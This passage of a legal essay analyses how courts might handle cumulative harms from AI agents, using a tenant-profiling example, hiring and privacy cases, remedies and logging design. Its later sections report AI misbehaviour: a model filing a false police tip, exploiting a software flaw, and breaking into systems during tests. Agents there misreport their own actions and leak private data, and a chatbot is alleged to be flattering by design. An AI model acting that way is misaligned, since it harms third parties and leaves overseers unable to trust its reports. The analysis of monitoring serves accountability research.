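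When a harm has a great many contributors, the test counts too many of them as causes. Suppose a river becomes poisonous once it contains 100 litres of a chemical, and 1,000 factories spill one litre each. Every factory belongs to some group of exactly 100 that would have poisoned the river, so every factory is a cause under the test. The *Restatement* makes an exception for trivial contributions to a sufficient set. The exception is fair to a factory that spills one litre beside a neighbour that spills 900, but a court that applied it to all 1,000 factories would leave nobody liable.

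Parfit's example of a thousand torturers, who each turn every victim's dial by one imperceptible step, raises the same problem in a purer form. Each torturer can say that the victims would have suffered even without that turn, and that no victim could have felt the difference. Since every torturer can make this defense, accepting it from one would mean excusing them all.

The philosopher Shelly Kagan (2011) replied in *Do I Make a Difference?* that the contributions cannot all be harmless. Suppose somebody asks a victim after every turn how the pain compares with the beginning, when there was none. The victim reports no difference early on and agony after the last turn, so some turn must have changed the answer. A torturer who does not know which turn that will be risks making things worse by pressing the button, and this is a reason not to press it.

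Kagan's argument is a good reason to blame the torturers, but it is less useful to someone suing one of them, because the plaintiff must prove that the defendant caused harm, not merely that the defendant risked causing it.

### How much of the asbestos came from one company

Asbestos cases have forced American courts to deal with small contributions to a harm. Many workers who became ill had handled products from dozens of companies over their careers. Some plaintiffs' experts testified that every exposure, however slight, contributed to the disease. By that reasoning, every company whose product a worker had handled would be a cause of the worker's illness.

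Several state supreme courts have rejected this kind of evidence. In *Borg-Warner v. Flores* (2007), a brake mechanic's case, the Texas court required evidence of roughly how much asbestos had come from the defendant's product. In *Betz v. Pneumo Abex* (2012), the Pennsylvania court found it contradictory for the expert to accept that the risk of disease depended on the dose and also call one fibre among millions a substantial cause.

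These rulings are hard on workers whose employers kept no record of which products they used. But without a requirement like this, a company that supplied one box of brake pads could face the same claim as one whose products filled a factory with dust.

The tenant's lawyer would make a similar mistake by having an expert testify that each of the 600 look-ups helped the agent discover the tenant's illness, because in the example above 590 of them contained no hint of it. The expert should instead identify the ten that did and show how the agent combined them.

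### When nobody knows whose product it was

In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the gap in the evidence was larger. Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a drug that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriage, and Sindell developed cancer as an adult. About 200 companies had made DES, many using the same formula, and she could not find out whose pills her mother had taken. The California Supreme Court allowed her to sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES on the market. Each would be liable in proportion to its market share unless it could show that it had not made the pills her mother had taken.

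Market-share liability helps when a product was harmful and only its maker is unknown. It is not really a rule about aggregate harm, because one company's pills may have done all the harm to a given woman. Courts have rarely extended it beyond DES, partly because few products are as interchangeable. Look-ups are not interchangeable, since one may reveal a hospital visit and another the price of a house. The rule might make more sense for identical messages from several companies' agents, if no record showed which company's agent had sent each one.

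### Proving a pattern

Proof of a pattern harm has to be statistical. Suppose a hiring tool assesses 200 equally qualified applicants, half of them over 40, and rejects 60 of the 100 older applicants and 40 of the 100 younger ones. If age had nothing to do with the rejections, a gap at least this large would arise by chance less than once in 100 times, so the result is evidence of a pattern. With only ten applicants in each group, six rejections against four would be the same percentage gap, but chance alone would produce one at least that large about two times in three, which is too often for the result to be evidence of a pattern.

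The tool rejected 60 older applicants. At the younger applicants' rate, it would have rejected 40, so it rejected about 20 because of their age. Each of the 60 has a one in three chance of being among those 20. None of them can therefore show that age was more likely than not the reason, although some were almost certainly right to complain. Statistics alone would prove an individual's case only if the tool rejected older applicants at more than twice the rate of younger ones.

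Discrimination law partly avoids this difficulty through disparate impact, a theory under which a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful because it disadvantages a protected group, even if nobody intended that. Under the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), a plaintiff in an age case must show a significant disparity, identify the specific practice at issue, and prove that the practice caused the disparity. The plaintiff does not have to prove at this stage of the case that the practice caused a particular person's rejection.

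### *Mobley v. Workday*

That order comes from the leading case testing these ideas against AI. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and that employers turned him down every time. Some rejections arrived within hours, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Judge Rita Lin had rejected his claim that Workday intended to discriminate but let the disparate-impact claims go ahead.

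In May 2025, Lin allowed the age claim to proceed provisionally as a collective action, which lets people with similar claims opt in. Workday objected that employers used its software in different ways and that applicants had different qualifications. Lin thought the applicants were alike in the way that mattered, because Workday's recommendations had allegedly made them all "compete on unequal footing". Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* quotes Lin's explanation that the tool might have little or no discriminatory effect at some employers. Those differences would not defeat the initial case if statistics could prove a net effect across all the employers.

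Lin's description of the harm avoids much of the problem of individual proof. An applicant who says "I would have got the job" has to rule out every other reason for the rejection, while one who complains of unequal competition only has to show that the tool assessed them and worked against their group. Each applicant may still have to prove what loss the unfairness caused, but that can come later.

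The case grew in June 2026, when Lin let claims under California's employment law proceed, holding that Workday could be directly liable for its own part in hiring. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026) describes a disability claim that also survived. It alleges that hiring tools can infer illness from signs such as medical leave, or patterns that suggest treatment and recovery. If that is right, the case involves a combined harm within a pattern harm, because the tool would be piecing together facts about each applicant much as the agent did with the tenant.

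More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On September 14, 2026, the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes as well. Workday opposed this on November 10 and asked the court to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features ever assessed most of those who joined. It also argues that the three features in dispute came from two companies, were trained on different data, and worked only when an employer switched them on. In other words, Workday disputes that there is a single practice whose total effect could be measured.

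Workday also challenges the proof of causation. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the parties exchanged does not include applicants' ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation. If the filings describe the evidence accurately, this is a serious gap, because a comparison like the one between 60 and 40 rejections requires knowing which applicants were over 40.

Another of its arguments is weaker. Workday points out that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This comparison reveals little about the feature's effect because most applications fail anyway. The plaintiffs say that people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and that employers made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications.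 Even if a tool cut older applicants' chances by a quarter, nearly all of them would still report rejection or silence from both groups of employers. Detecting such an effect would require comparing success rates.

Workday also argues, according to HR Dive, that the federal age law gives job applicants no disparate-impact claim, as two federal appeals courts have held. Lin will hear the class and collective motions on March 9, 2027. No court has yet found that Workday's tools disadvantaged anyone.

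### Harm that builds up over years of use

Some harms develop slowly in a person who may also have had other troubles. In 2026 American juries began deciding whether social media had caused such harm. A 20-year-old woman, called Kaley by her lawyers, testified in Los Angeles that she had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and had been on social media "all day long" as a child. She argued that features such as endless feeds, autoplay and notifications had addicted her and worsened her mental health. Nobody could say which video or notification had harmed her, so the case concerned the platforms' design.

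Her lawyers had to show that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in causing her harm (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable*), but not that it was the only cause. Meta, which owns Instagram, blamed her turbulent home life and stressed that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. YouTube argued that her exposure was tiny, because she had watched its short videos for an average of about a minute a day since they launched in 2020.

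In March, ten of the 12 jurors found both companies liable. The jury awarded Kaley $3 million in compensation and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. It also found that the companies knew their platforms were dangerous, or likely to be, when minors used them, and had failed to warn users adequately.

Federal law generally shields platforms from liability for what their users post, so the judge told jurors to ignore the content of what Kaley had seen. They therefore had to decide whether the platforms' design had harmed her, even though an endless feed would probably not addict anyone if the posts were dull.

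The verdict could still be overturned. The trial judge let it stand in June, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026), but ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026) reports that Meta appealed in July. The main dispute is still over other possible causes of the harm. Before the next trials, the two sides argued over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*. Such evidence could point to a different cause or explain why a child was especially vulnerable to the design. Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial* reports that Meta settled with the next plaintiff during jury selection, leaving Snap as the only defendant.

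New Mexico sued Meta, and in March a jury found that the company had broken state law by harming children's mental health and safety. In August, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle with 48 states, according to ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026). The settlement ended a federal trial in Oakland, California, in its second week, so no jury decided whether the design had harmed children across those states.

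On October 14, eight states filed similar suits against OpenAI in their own courts, four months after Florida sued the company. They allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, reinforces delusions and sometimes encourages people to harm themselves or others. The claim closest to aggregate harm, reported in Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), is that OpenAI designed the chatbot to be overly agreeable and to imitate compassion so that people would trust it and use it for longer. One flattering reply does little harm, but months of agreement might help entrench a delusion. The allegation about medical advice is different because a single answer could injure someone.

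OpenAI points to its safeguards for young users, including parental controls and reminders to take breaks. It also argues that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). That average is a fair reply to any suggestion that most teenagers are hooked, but it reveals little about the heaviest users, who are the most likely to have suffered from prolonged use.

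The states are suing under consumer protection laws, which generally focus on whether a company misled people or treated them unfairly, so a state seeking penalties can often succeed without proving what made a particular child ill. Someone who sues over their own illness must prove what caused it. They may have better evidence than Kaley had, because a chat history contains both sides of the conversation and a doctor could compare it with the course of the illness. None of the states' suits against OpenAI has produced a finding yet.

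### Small acts that do not add up

Small influences repeated over months may add up to only a small effect. Suppose a chatbot covertly argues against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject comes up. After eight weeks, the users' opinions might have barely moved, while a single conversation in which it argued openly might have moved them much further.

A lawyer who estimated the covert campaign's effect by multiplying a little persuasion by eight weeks would then be badly wrong. People may forget a passing remark before they hear the next one, or the subject may come up too rarely for the remarks to matter. Either way, the number of acts would be poor evidence of how much harm they did. A court should ask for evidence of the total effect, such as a comparison with similar people without the same exposure.

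OpenAI and the social media companies can reasonably raise this possibility against anyone who treats long use as proof of harm, but it does not defeat the claims against the companies. An opinion about economic policy is very different from a delusion or a compulsive habit, and a chatbot that always agrees with someone is not arguing against that person's views.

### Disclosure and presumptions in the European Union

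In most of these disputes the company holds the evidence. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies from December 2026, tries to make this less of an obstacle. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects. The injured person must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but the Directive makes the defect and the causal link, though not the damage, easier to prove.

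Someone who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask a court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

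Separate presumptions deal with causation. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. If proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, especially because of technical complexity, the injured person may need to show only that a defect is likely, that a causal link is likely, or both. The court then presumes whichever of these is too difficult to prove. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, for example by showing that something else caused the damage.

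These rules could help someone whose illness developed over months of using a defective chatbot. The Directive also extends the usual ten-year limit on claims to 25 years when an injury is slow to appear. But if an agent works as its maker intended, a claimant may obtain a complete log through disclosure and still find no defect.

If the tenant lived in the European Union, she would usually have to sue the agent's developer, because a company that only uses a product is not its manufacturer. She could make the same argument about the missing per-person limit as in America, but it would be considerably stronger if a mandatory safety rule required such a limit, because breaking the rule could trigger the presumption of a defect. She would also need an injury that the Directive covers. Psychological harm counts only if it is medically recognised, so a diagnosed anxiety disorder could qualify,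 but ordinary distress or the loss of her privacy would not.

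## Counting violations and setting the remedy

If the tenant wins, the amount she recovers may depend on how many wrongs the court counts. The count does not affect ordinary compensation, because the court tries to value what she lost. But a loss of privacy is hard to value, so some statutes set a fixed sum for each violation, known as statutory damages. The unit of assessment then determines both whether there was a wrong and the size of the award.

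### Fingerprints at White Castle

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to get written consent before they collect fingerprints, face scans and similar data. A person can claim $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one, without proving actual loss.

Latrina Cothron managed a restaurant for the hamburger chain White Castle, which made employees scan a fingerprint to see their pay stubs or use a computer. The company did not ask for her consent until 2018. When she sued, the company argued that she was too late because any claim arose at the first scan after the Act took effect in 2008. She replied that every scan gave her a new claim. The dispute about counting violations began, as in *Morgan*, as a dispute about time limits.

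In the Illinois Supreme Court's *Cothron v. White Castle System, Inc.* (2023), four of the seven justices agreed with Cothron that each fingerprint scan was a separate violation. They reasoned that the scanning system had to capture her fingerprint each time to compare it with the stored copy. White Castle estimated that counting this way could cost it more than $17 billion for up to 9,500 current and former employees, or about $1.8 million each. The majority answered that courts must follow clear statutory language even when the results are harsh. It also quoted a federal court's warning that companies would have little incentive to start complying if later violations had no legal consequences.

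Justice Overstreet, dissenting for three justices, argued that a person loses control of a fingerprint only once. The later scans gave White Castle nothing it did not already have, just as a man who repeatedly tells a friend his middle name reveals it only the first time.

Overstreet describes the harm better, but the majority was right about the incentive. The majority tried to soften the result by saying that judges could award less, and that nothing in the Act suggested that it was meant to destroy businesses financially. This would have left White Castle facing damages of up to $17 billion, with little guidance on how much a judge would award. The majority asked the legislature to reconsider the question.

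### The 2024 amendment and older claims

The Illinois legislature amended the Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) in August 2024. Inside Privacy's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) explains that a company that repeatedly collects the same biometric data from the same person by the same method now commits a single violation. That person can recover statutory damages at most once.

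Federal trial judges disagreed about whether the amendment covered lawsuits already filed. On April 1, 2026, the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, held in *Clay v. Union Pacific* that it did. Under Illinois law, a change to substantive rights normally applies only to the future, while a change to procedure or remedies also applies to pending cases. According to Jackson Lewis' *BIPA Cases* (2026), the court reasoned that the amendment changed only the damages and not companies' duties. One plaintiff had been seeking $7.5 million, or $5,000 for each of 1,500 violations, but after the ruling he could recover at most $5,000.

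Even a change of that size can be called procedural because companies still need the same consent as before. The Seventh Circuit's ruling does not settle this question of state law. Thompson Coburn's *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively* pointed out that no Illinois appellate court had yet addressed it. State judges do not have to follow *Clay*, and Jackson Lewis expects some of the federal cases to return to state court because the claims may now be too small for federal jurisdiction.

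Counting by person can still produce a large total. Young (2026), in *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans*, reports on a class action over facial recognition in Apple's Photos app, in which up to 6.5 million people could seek $5,000 each, or $32.5 billion in all. That total may shrink, because the Seventh Circuit has also held that the Act does not cover biometric data that stays on a user's own device, according to Mayer Brown's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Does Not Reach Biometric Data That Remains* (2026). But the plaintiffs allege that Apple also stored the data on its servers.

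### Three prices for the same 600 look-ups

How violations are counted matters more with AI agents. Suppose a company's agent checks a customer's voiceprint without consent every two seconds during an hour-long task. At $1,000 per check, the company would owe $1.8 million for a harm hardly greater than that of the first check. But if all the checks count as one violation, a company that has already broken the rule can continue for a year without owing more.

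Assume that a statute made the screening company's research unlawful and set damages of $1,000 per violation. The table shows what the company would owe the tenant, and what it would owe if it had treated 10,000 people the same way.

| What counts as one violation | Owed to the tenant | Owed to 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Each look-up | $600,000 | $6 billion |
| Each client | $3,000 | $30 million |
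| The whole course of conduct | $1,000 | $10 million |

Counting by look-up would make sense if each look-up were wrong in itself, as each scan without consent was in *Cothron*. Here each look-up was lawful, so this count would punish the company 600 times for acts it was free to do. A statute with a monthly cap could count only the look-ups above the cap. With a cap of 300, the company would owe $300,000, which still seems far too much for one profile.

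The case for counting by client is stronger if all three landlords received the profile, because three strangers then learned about her illness. Even Overstreet would have counted each disclosure to a new recipient separately. If the landlords received nothing, the number of clients measures only how many times the company was paid.

Counting the course of conduct as one violation fits the harm best while the profile remains in the company's files, since there is one woman, one profile and one loss of privacy. But damages for one violation may be too small to deter the company. Suppose it charges three landlords $50 each per tenant, or $150 in all, and only one tenant in 100 finds out and sues. Damages of $1,000 would then cost the company an average of $10 per tenant, so it would make more money by continuing to break the law.

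A legislature can fix this without multiplying the count. If it set damages at $20,000 for the whole course, the average cost would be $200 per tenant, more than the company earns from the work. The number of violations should reflect how many times someone was wronged, and the sum for each can reflect how much the defendant gains and how rarely anyone catches it. A range of sums would also let a court charge more for a course that lasted a year than for one that lasted a day. (The 40 messages would be a separate course with its own sum.)

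### Who can sue when the harm is thin

A federal court can hear a claim only from someone who has suffered a concrete injury, a requirement called standing. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court applied it to a class of 8,185 people. TransUnion, a credit reporting company, had compared only first and last names when it marked their files as possible matches for a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. Sergio Ramirez discovered the alert when a car dealer refused to sell to him. A jury awarded the class more than $60 million.

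The Court held, five to four, that class members had standing to seek damages for the false alerts only if TransUnion had sent their reports to businesses, which it had done for 1,853 of them. The other 6,332 had the same alert in their files, but the company had not sent it to any business during the period at issue. The majority compared this to an insulting letter that its writer leaves in a drawer. Justice Thomas dissented, arguing that Congress had given consumers a right to accurate files and that TransUnion had violated it.

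Under the decision, if the landlords received the tenant's profile, she can point to the disclosure of private information, which the Court listed among the injuries that courts have traditionally recognised. If the profile stayed on the company's server, she would probably have no federal claim for damages, even though the agent had done the same research. State courts can be more generous. Illinois, for example, allows biometric claims without proof of loss.

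Even a tenant with standing may not find a lawyer willing to take a case worth $1,000. A class action can make such claims worth bringing, but it may achieve little, as a lawsuit against Clearview AI shows. Clearview copies people's photographs from public websites and uses AI to build a searchable database of faces. A search can reveal someone's name, relationships, politics and religion, so the company does to people across a whole country much of what the agent did to the tenant.

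*In re Clearview AI*, the Seventh Circuit's July 2026 opinion as copied on FindLaw, describes a settlement for everyone in the United States whose face was in the company's database. A mediator who had seen Clearview's accounts said it could not pay even tens of millions of dollars, so the class would receive the value of a 23% stake in the company, worth about $51.75 million in January 2024, if Clearview was sold or listed its shares. Alternatively, a court-appointed settlement master could sell the stake or demand a share of revenue. Each Illinois resident would get ten shares of the fund, each resident of California, New York or Virginia would get five, and every other class member would get one.

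The Seventh Circuit threw out the trial judge's approval because nobody had negotiated solely for the people who would get one share. It did not object in principle to paying them with a stake in the company. Two objectors had complained that this would make victims richer as the invasion of their privacy grew, but the court gave the complaint little weight because they had not identified any statute that Clearview's current business clearly violated. The court also called the nationwide claim speculative, partly because the photographs were already public. The tenant's lawyer should expect the same objection about her 600 public sources.

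Public enforcement can deal with some of these problems. A state attorney general suing in state court does not usually need a victim with a concrete injury, and can seek a penalty for the whole pattern without dividing it among millions of people. Officials may also care more about stopping the conduct than about obtaining a fund to pay lawyers. In the Clearview appeal, a bipartisan coalition of states argued that a settlement without an order to stop was unfair. According to Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025), they wanted at least a way for everyone in the nationwide class to opt out. But an attorney general with a small staff may never hear of one tenant's case, so private claims are still worth keeping.

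### Dividing the damages

When several defendants are liable, a court must decide whether each owes the full amount or only a share. Suppose a jury values the tenant's distress at $90,000 and assigns 60% of the fault to the screening company, 30% to the developer and 10% to the landlords together. The screening company then goes bankrupt. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so the tenant collects $36,000. Under joint and several liability, she can collect all $90,000 from the developer, which must then try to recover the others' shares.

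The second rule protects her if the company goes bankrupt, but it could make a developer pay for a customer's decisions. States differ. California generally makes negligent defendants fully liable for economic losses, such as medical bills, but only for their own shares of distress and other non-economic harm. This disadvantages victims of aggregate surveillance, who often have little to claim except distress.

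Full liability is easiest to defend for a business that could see or limit the total. The screening company could do this, but the landlords could not. The number of look-ups is a poor basis for dividing damages over the profile, because one landlord's 200 look-ups might have supplied every hint of her illness.

Counting works better for the messages. If a careful company would have sent 35 of the 40, the simplest division would make the defendant pay for an eighth of the tenant's distress. The British steelworker in *Wardlaw* recovered in full even though much of the dust was lawful, but nobody had asked the court to divide his damages. An English court did divide damages in *Holtby v. Brigham & Cowan* (2000). The defendant had employed a man for about half the time he was exposed to asbestos, and the court made it pay 75% of his damages to allow for the uncertainty. A court could similarly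 award the tenant more than an eighth if the last messages upset her more than the first.

### Ordering a company to stop

The tenant needs an injunction to stop the agent from starting again, because an award of money does not prevent that. An injunction is a court order that a defendant can be punished for disobeying. To get one, she would have to show a real risk of repetition, for example because she was applying for another flat that used the same company.

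A court is not barred from making such an order just because each look-up is lawful. In *Swift & Co. v. United States* (1905), the government accused the largest meat-packing companies of a scheme to control prices, and the companies replied that several of the acts were lawful. Justice Holmes answered that "the plan may make the parts unlawful". But the Supreme Court removed a clause from the order that forbade the companies to restrain trade by "any other method or device", because they could not have known what would put them in contempt of court. Like *Continental Ore*, the decision helps only once the law has defined the acts taken together as a wrong.

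Federal rules now require an injunction to describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail, which can mean specifying a distance. The photographer Ron Galella pursued Jacqueline Onassis and her children for years. Taking one picture of her in the street was legal, but the years of pursuit led a trial judge to order him to stay 50 yards away from her. In 1973 an appeals court reduced the distance to 25 feet, which kept him from crowding her but still let him take pictures.

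A good order would limit the screening company to 20 look-ups on the tenant in any 12 months, across all clients, and only into her rental history and income. It would forbid the company to record or infer her religion, her health or the hours when she is out, and it would cover every copy of the agent and any software that replaced it. The company could program these limits, and a judge could use the log to check that it had followed them. An order not to "investigate the tenant excessively" would be too vague, and a ban on all look-ups would prevent the company from checking her rental history. The company might still object that an order against passing on true facts restricts free speech, so the judge would need a strong privacy interest to justify that part.

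### Deleting the profile

Deletion suits a combined harm particularly well, because it removes the result and leaves the lawful look-ups alone. There is a precedent for this remedy. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, required Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, to delete the facial recognition models it had developed with users' photographs, as well as some of the photographs. A court could order the screening company to delete the tenant's profile, any copies it controls and any notes from which a later session of the agent could reconstruct the profile.

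The landlords would also have to delete their copies if they were parties to the case, though no order could make them forget what they had read. As long as the sources remain public, an agent could rebuild the profile for a few dollars, so the deletion order needs to be paired with an injunction against compiling it again. The order should let the company keep a restricted record of how many look-ups it makes about her, since otherwise nobody could tell whether it was complying with the injunction.

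## Keeping records that reveal a cumulative harm in time

The screening company could have noticed on day 13 that its agent was making too many look-ups about the tenant, but only if it had counted look-ups per person. It probably had the data. Kolt points out that AI agents, unlike human ones, can be built to record their own activity in detail. But they work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to read most of the record, so the company has to decide in advance what to add up.

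### What each entry must contain

A log usually has one entry for each action an agent takes. To group related actions later, the company needs six facts in each entry. The table uses a look-up from day 14.

| Fact | Entry for one look-up | What the company can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Model version, session 41 of 90 | Find a faulty version and connect the sessions |
| Principal | The second landlord | Identify who ordered the work |
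| Target | The tenant, under one fixed reference | Add up everything the agent did about her |
| Purpose | Checking rental history | Notice work that goes beyond screening |
| Action | Read one page of a local newspaper | Count look-ups and messages separately |
| Time | Day 14, 10:32 | Count within a period and establish the order |

The target is the easiest detail to leave out, because engineers mostly use logs to fix faults and send bills, and for that they need to know which client and which program were involved. The tenant's name might appear only in the text of a search query.

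*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes logging as a foundational safeguard. It recommends recording every action, every handoff between agents and the intermediate results, and giving each running copy of an agent its own lasting identifier, linked to its principal. Investigators could then reconstruct the events that led to a failure. In the tenant's case, they would have had no failure to start from, since all 90 sessions went as planned. A company could keep all these records and still miss the total because it never sorted them by target.

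The software that runs the agent should write the log, because an agent's own account of its work can be wrong. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes two weeks in which 20 researchers tried to make agents with email accounts and file access misbehave. One researcher asked an agent to list the emails it had received over 12 hours. It listed six, then 18 when asked to check again. Another agent reported that it had deleted a secret, but its owner could still see the email in the mailbox. The study was designed to find failures, not to measure how common they are, and the agents ran on an early and unreliable set-up. Still, similar errors could make an agent's own record of 600 look-ups unreliable.

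### A limit per client and a limit per person

Suppose the company's software alerts a manager at 250 look-ups. Whether the alert ever comes depends on what the software counts.

| What the software counts | Highest total in 30 days | When the alert comes |
|---|---|---|
| Look-ups in one session | 7 | Never |
| Look-ups for one landlord | 200 | Never |
| Look-ups about the tenant | 600 | Day 13 |

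At 20 look-ups a day, the agent has made 240 about her by the end of day 12 and passes 250 on day 13. By then each landlord has received only about 83, which looks unremarkable in that landlord's file.

An alert on day 13 could let the company prevent the other 350 look-ups, but it might come too late to keep her illness private. In the earlier example, where any four of ten scattered hints revealed the illness, the agent would have found four within the first 250 look-ups about 66% of the time. An alert at 60 look-ups would come at the end of day 3, when the chance that the agent had found four hints was only about 1%. A company that wants to prevent a combined harm therefore needs a warning well before the research becomes plainly excessive.

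The records need a separate count of the messages sent to each recipient. If the agent spaced the 40 messages evenly, the eighth would arrive on the sixth day and break a limit of seven in any seven days, but each landlord's file would contain only about three a week.

### How long records must last

A count cannot include entries that the company has deleted. If the company erased each look-up after 12 days, it would never hold more than 240 about the tenant, and the alert at 250 would never go off. The company must keep records for at least as long as the harm takes to build up, which may be far longer than a month. Kaley's claim against Instagram and YouTube, for example, concerned years of use that began in childhood. An agent that spread the same 600 look-ups over two years would make 25 a month and could produce an equally complete profile.

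Evidence for a lawsuit has to last longer still. The tenant might not hear about the profile until a landlord mentions it a year later. To prove causation, her lawyer would need to know which pages held the hints and when the agent read them. American courts can penalise a company for losing electronic records after it should have expected a lawsuit, but usually not for deleting them on a routine schedule before anyone complained.

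The European Union's AI Act requires developers of AI systems that it classes as high-risk to design them to log events automatically. Deployers must monitor how the system operates, following the developer's instructions, and report risks and serious incidents. Developers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. Developers must also continue to collect information about how a system performs after they have sold it.

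None of these duties applies yet to the kind of system a screening company might use. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed them for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and credit assessment, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, gives the new starting date as December 2, 2027. Even then, the duties might not cover the tenant's agent, because the Act's list includes systems that assess a person's creditworthiness but does not mention private tenant screening as such.

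The Act also does not require deployers to sort their logs by the person affected. It specifies what a log must contain for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, but it is much more general about other systems. A company could apparently meet the retention duty by keeping 90 separate session logs for six months without ever learning the total. The duty to monitor is more promising, because a developer's instructions could require deployers to count look-ups by person. A deployer that ignored this requirement would be breaking the Act.

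Six months is also short compared with the 25 years that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive allows for claims over injuries that are slow to appear. A manufacturer may be unable to disclose a log because it lawfully deleted it decades before the claim.

### How quickly companies find bad acts in their own logs

Several incidents in 2026 provide evidence about whether AI companies notice what their agents have done. They are not evidence about harm that accumulates from individually innocent acts, because most of the acts were improper on their own.

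On July 18, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, saying it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam in the website's records and never forwarded to the police. The police learned of it from Anthropic on October 7, 81 days after the model sent it. That delay includes the time Anthropic took both to find the tip and to report it. But the tenant's agent finished its work in 30 days, so a company that moved at this pace would discover the problem long after the profile was complete.

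The tip was one of several cases Anthropic disclosed that week. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four groups, including running commands on a server through a software flaw and accessing data that required a fee. The company judged the real-world impact minimal. A reviewer could have recognised any of these entries as a problem without knowing what came before.

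A search can miss incidents even when the records exist, as happened in an earlier investigation. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three break-ins to other organisations' systems. The search left out a set of transcripts from sessions that also turned out to have had internet access. Anthropic discovered them in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator, and they contained a fourth break-in, from January. If every transcript had reliably recorded whether the session was online, Anthropic could have selected the right ones from the start. Similarly, if a log has no field for the target of each action, an investigator can't readily select the actions that affected the tenant.

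Describing how Anthropic uncovered a Chinese hacking operation, Klein told CyberScoop that investigators look at many requests and answers together because a single cybersecurity request may be malicious or legitimate. Those investigators were looking for a known kind of wrongdoing, while the screening company would be looking for a combined effect that no law clearly forbids.

### The cost of false alarms

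After finding the fourth break-in, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that a simple first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, just under 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is modestly reassuring about the method, since it found every case the company already knew about, but Claude had to review millions of flagged transcripts to find them.

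A screening company would face the same trade-off on a smaller scale. Suppose it checks 10,000 people a month, and ten of the checks are as excessive as the tenant's. Some ordinary checks also take many look-ups, perhaps because the applicant has a common name or has lived in several states. If 2% of ordinary checks pass 250 look-ups, an alert set at that level would give a manager about 210 cases a month, which would take 35 hours to review at ten minutes each. If 15% pass 60 look-ups, an alert set there would produce about 1,500 cases and 250 hours of work. Only about one in 150 of those cases would be serious, and a manager who had opened a hundred harmless files in a row would probably stop reading carefully.

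At 60 look-ups, the company could have software pause the agent and check whether the remaining work concerned rent or income. A person could then review only the doubtful cases and any that reached 250. The early warning would take little staff time, but software would be making most of the decisions.

### When the log becomes the dossier

Counting by person has a more serious drawback, because the joined records would themselves be most of a profile. Joining the company's records turns three files on the tenant, with 200 look-ups in each, into one list of 600 pages about her life. Even if the list leaves out the text of the pages, their addresses might include a patients' support group and a parish newsletter. An employee or a thief could give the list to another agent and have it write the profile again for a few dollars. The police might also ask for the list, and *Chatrie* protects phone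 locations, not business records in general.

Agents should not be able to read such a list either. An agent in the study by Shapira and colleagues refused to give a stranger a Social Security number from an email. When the stranger asked for the whole email, the agent sent it unredacted, including the number, a bank account and medical details.

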